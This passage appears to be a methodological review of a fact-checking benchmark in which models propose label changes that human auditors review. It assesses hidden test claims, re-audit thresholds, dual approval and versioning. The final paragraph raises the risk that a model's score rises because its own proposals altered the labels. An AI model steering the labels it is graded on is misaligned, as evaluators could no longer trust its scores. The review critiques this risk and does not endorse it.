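Hidden test claims are the best of the paper's safeguards, because their labels do not depend on any auditor's opinion. If auditors start accepting wrong arguments of the kinds tested, accuracy on these claims should fall. Their main weakness is that only 23 of them are supported. If auditors became too strict and wrongly rejected 20% of supported claims instead of 5%, they would get only three or four more test claims wrong. Accuracy would drop by about 2.4 points, which could be mistaken for chance variation. The same change would make another 11% of the labels on ordinary claims wrong, because 73%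 of those claims are supported. Using equal numbers of supported and unsupported test claims, and reporting accuracy separately for each, would make the change much easier to see.

The test claims are also narrower than many of the claims they represent. One report called reinforcement learning the most promising approach to scheduling under uncertainty, and an expert had to read several recent surveys to label this inconclusive. Test claims with a swapped citation or a single statistic don't test that kind of judgement. The specialists have now seen the answers, so testing them again would require new claims.

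A second safeguard is an expert re-audit once models have changed more than 5% of the labels. In the full benchmark of 944 claims, models could change about 47 labels before a re-audit. Five per cent is more than the gap between DeepFact-Eval's scores with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, so the threshold is too loose for comparing strong models. The experts would also need to check some unchallenged labels as controls.

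To control costs, Huang and colleagues will run an audit only when a challenger beats the current benchmark on the test claims. This keeps out poor models, but it also excludes a weaker model that correctly rates some claims the others get wrong. They intend to continue until accuracy on the test claims reaches 100%. That target is slightly too high, since the specialists disputed the official answer to one of the test claims.

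The researchers also tried accepting a change only when a human auditor and a model auditor both approved it. This raised accuracy after the second audit from 86% to 88%, but lowered it after the third from 90.9% to 90.2%, a difference of one claim. Requiring two approvals blocked some good changes along with the bad ones.

About a month after the last audit, the specialists labelled the ordinary claims again, with all the models' labels and rationales visible, and gave the same answer 92.7% of the time. A specialist who had been persuaded by a bad argument could easily have been persuaded by it again, so this result shows that the labels are stable but is only weak evidence that they are right.

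Every version of the benchmark has a number and a list of changes, and researchers must state which version they used when they publish a score. They can also re-score a model's saved answers on a later version. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) recommends reporting results across versions and documenting the changes between them. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a public store of evaluation results, keeps a disputed record unchanged, marks it as disputed and adds the new result beside it. With such records, a reader could check whether a model's score rose because its answers improved or because its own proposals had changed the labels.
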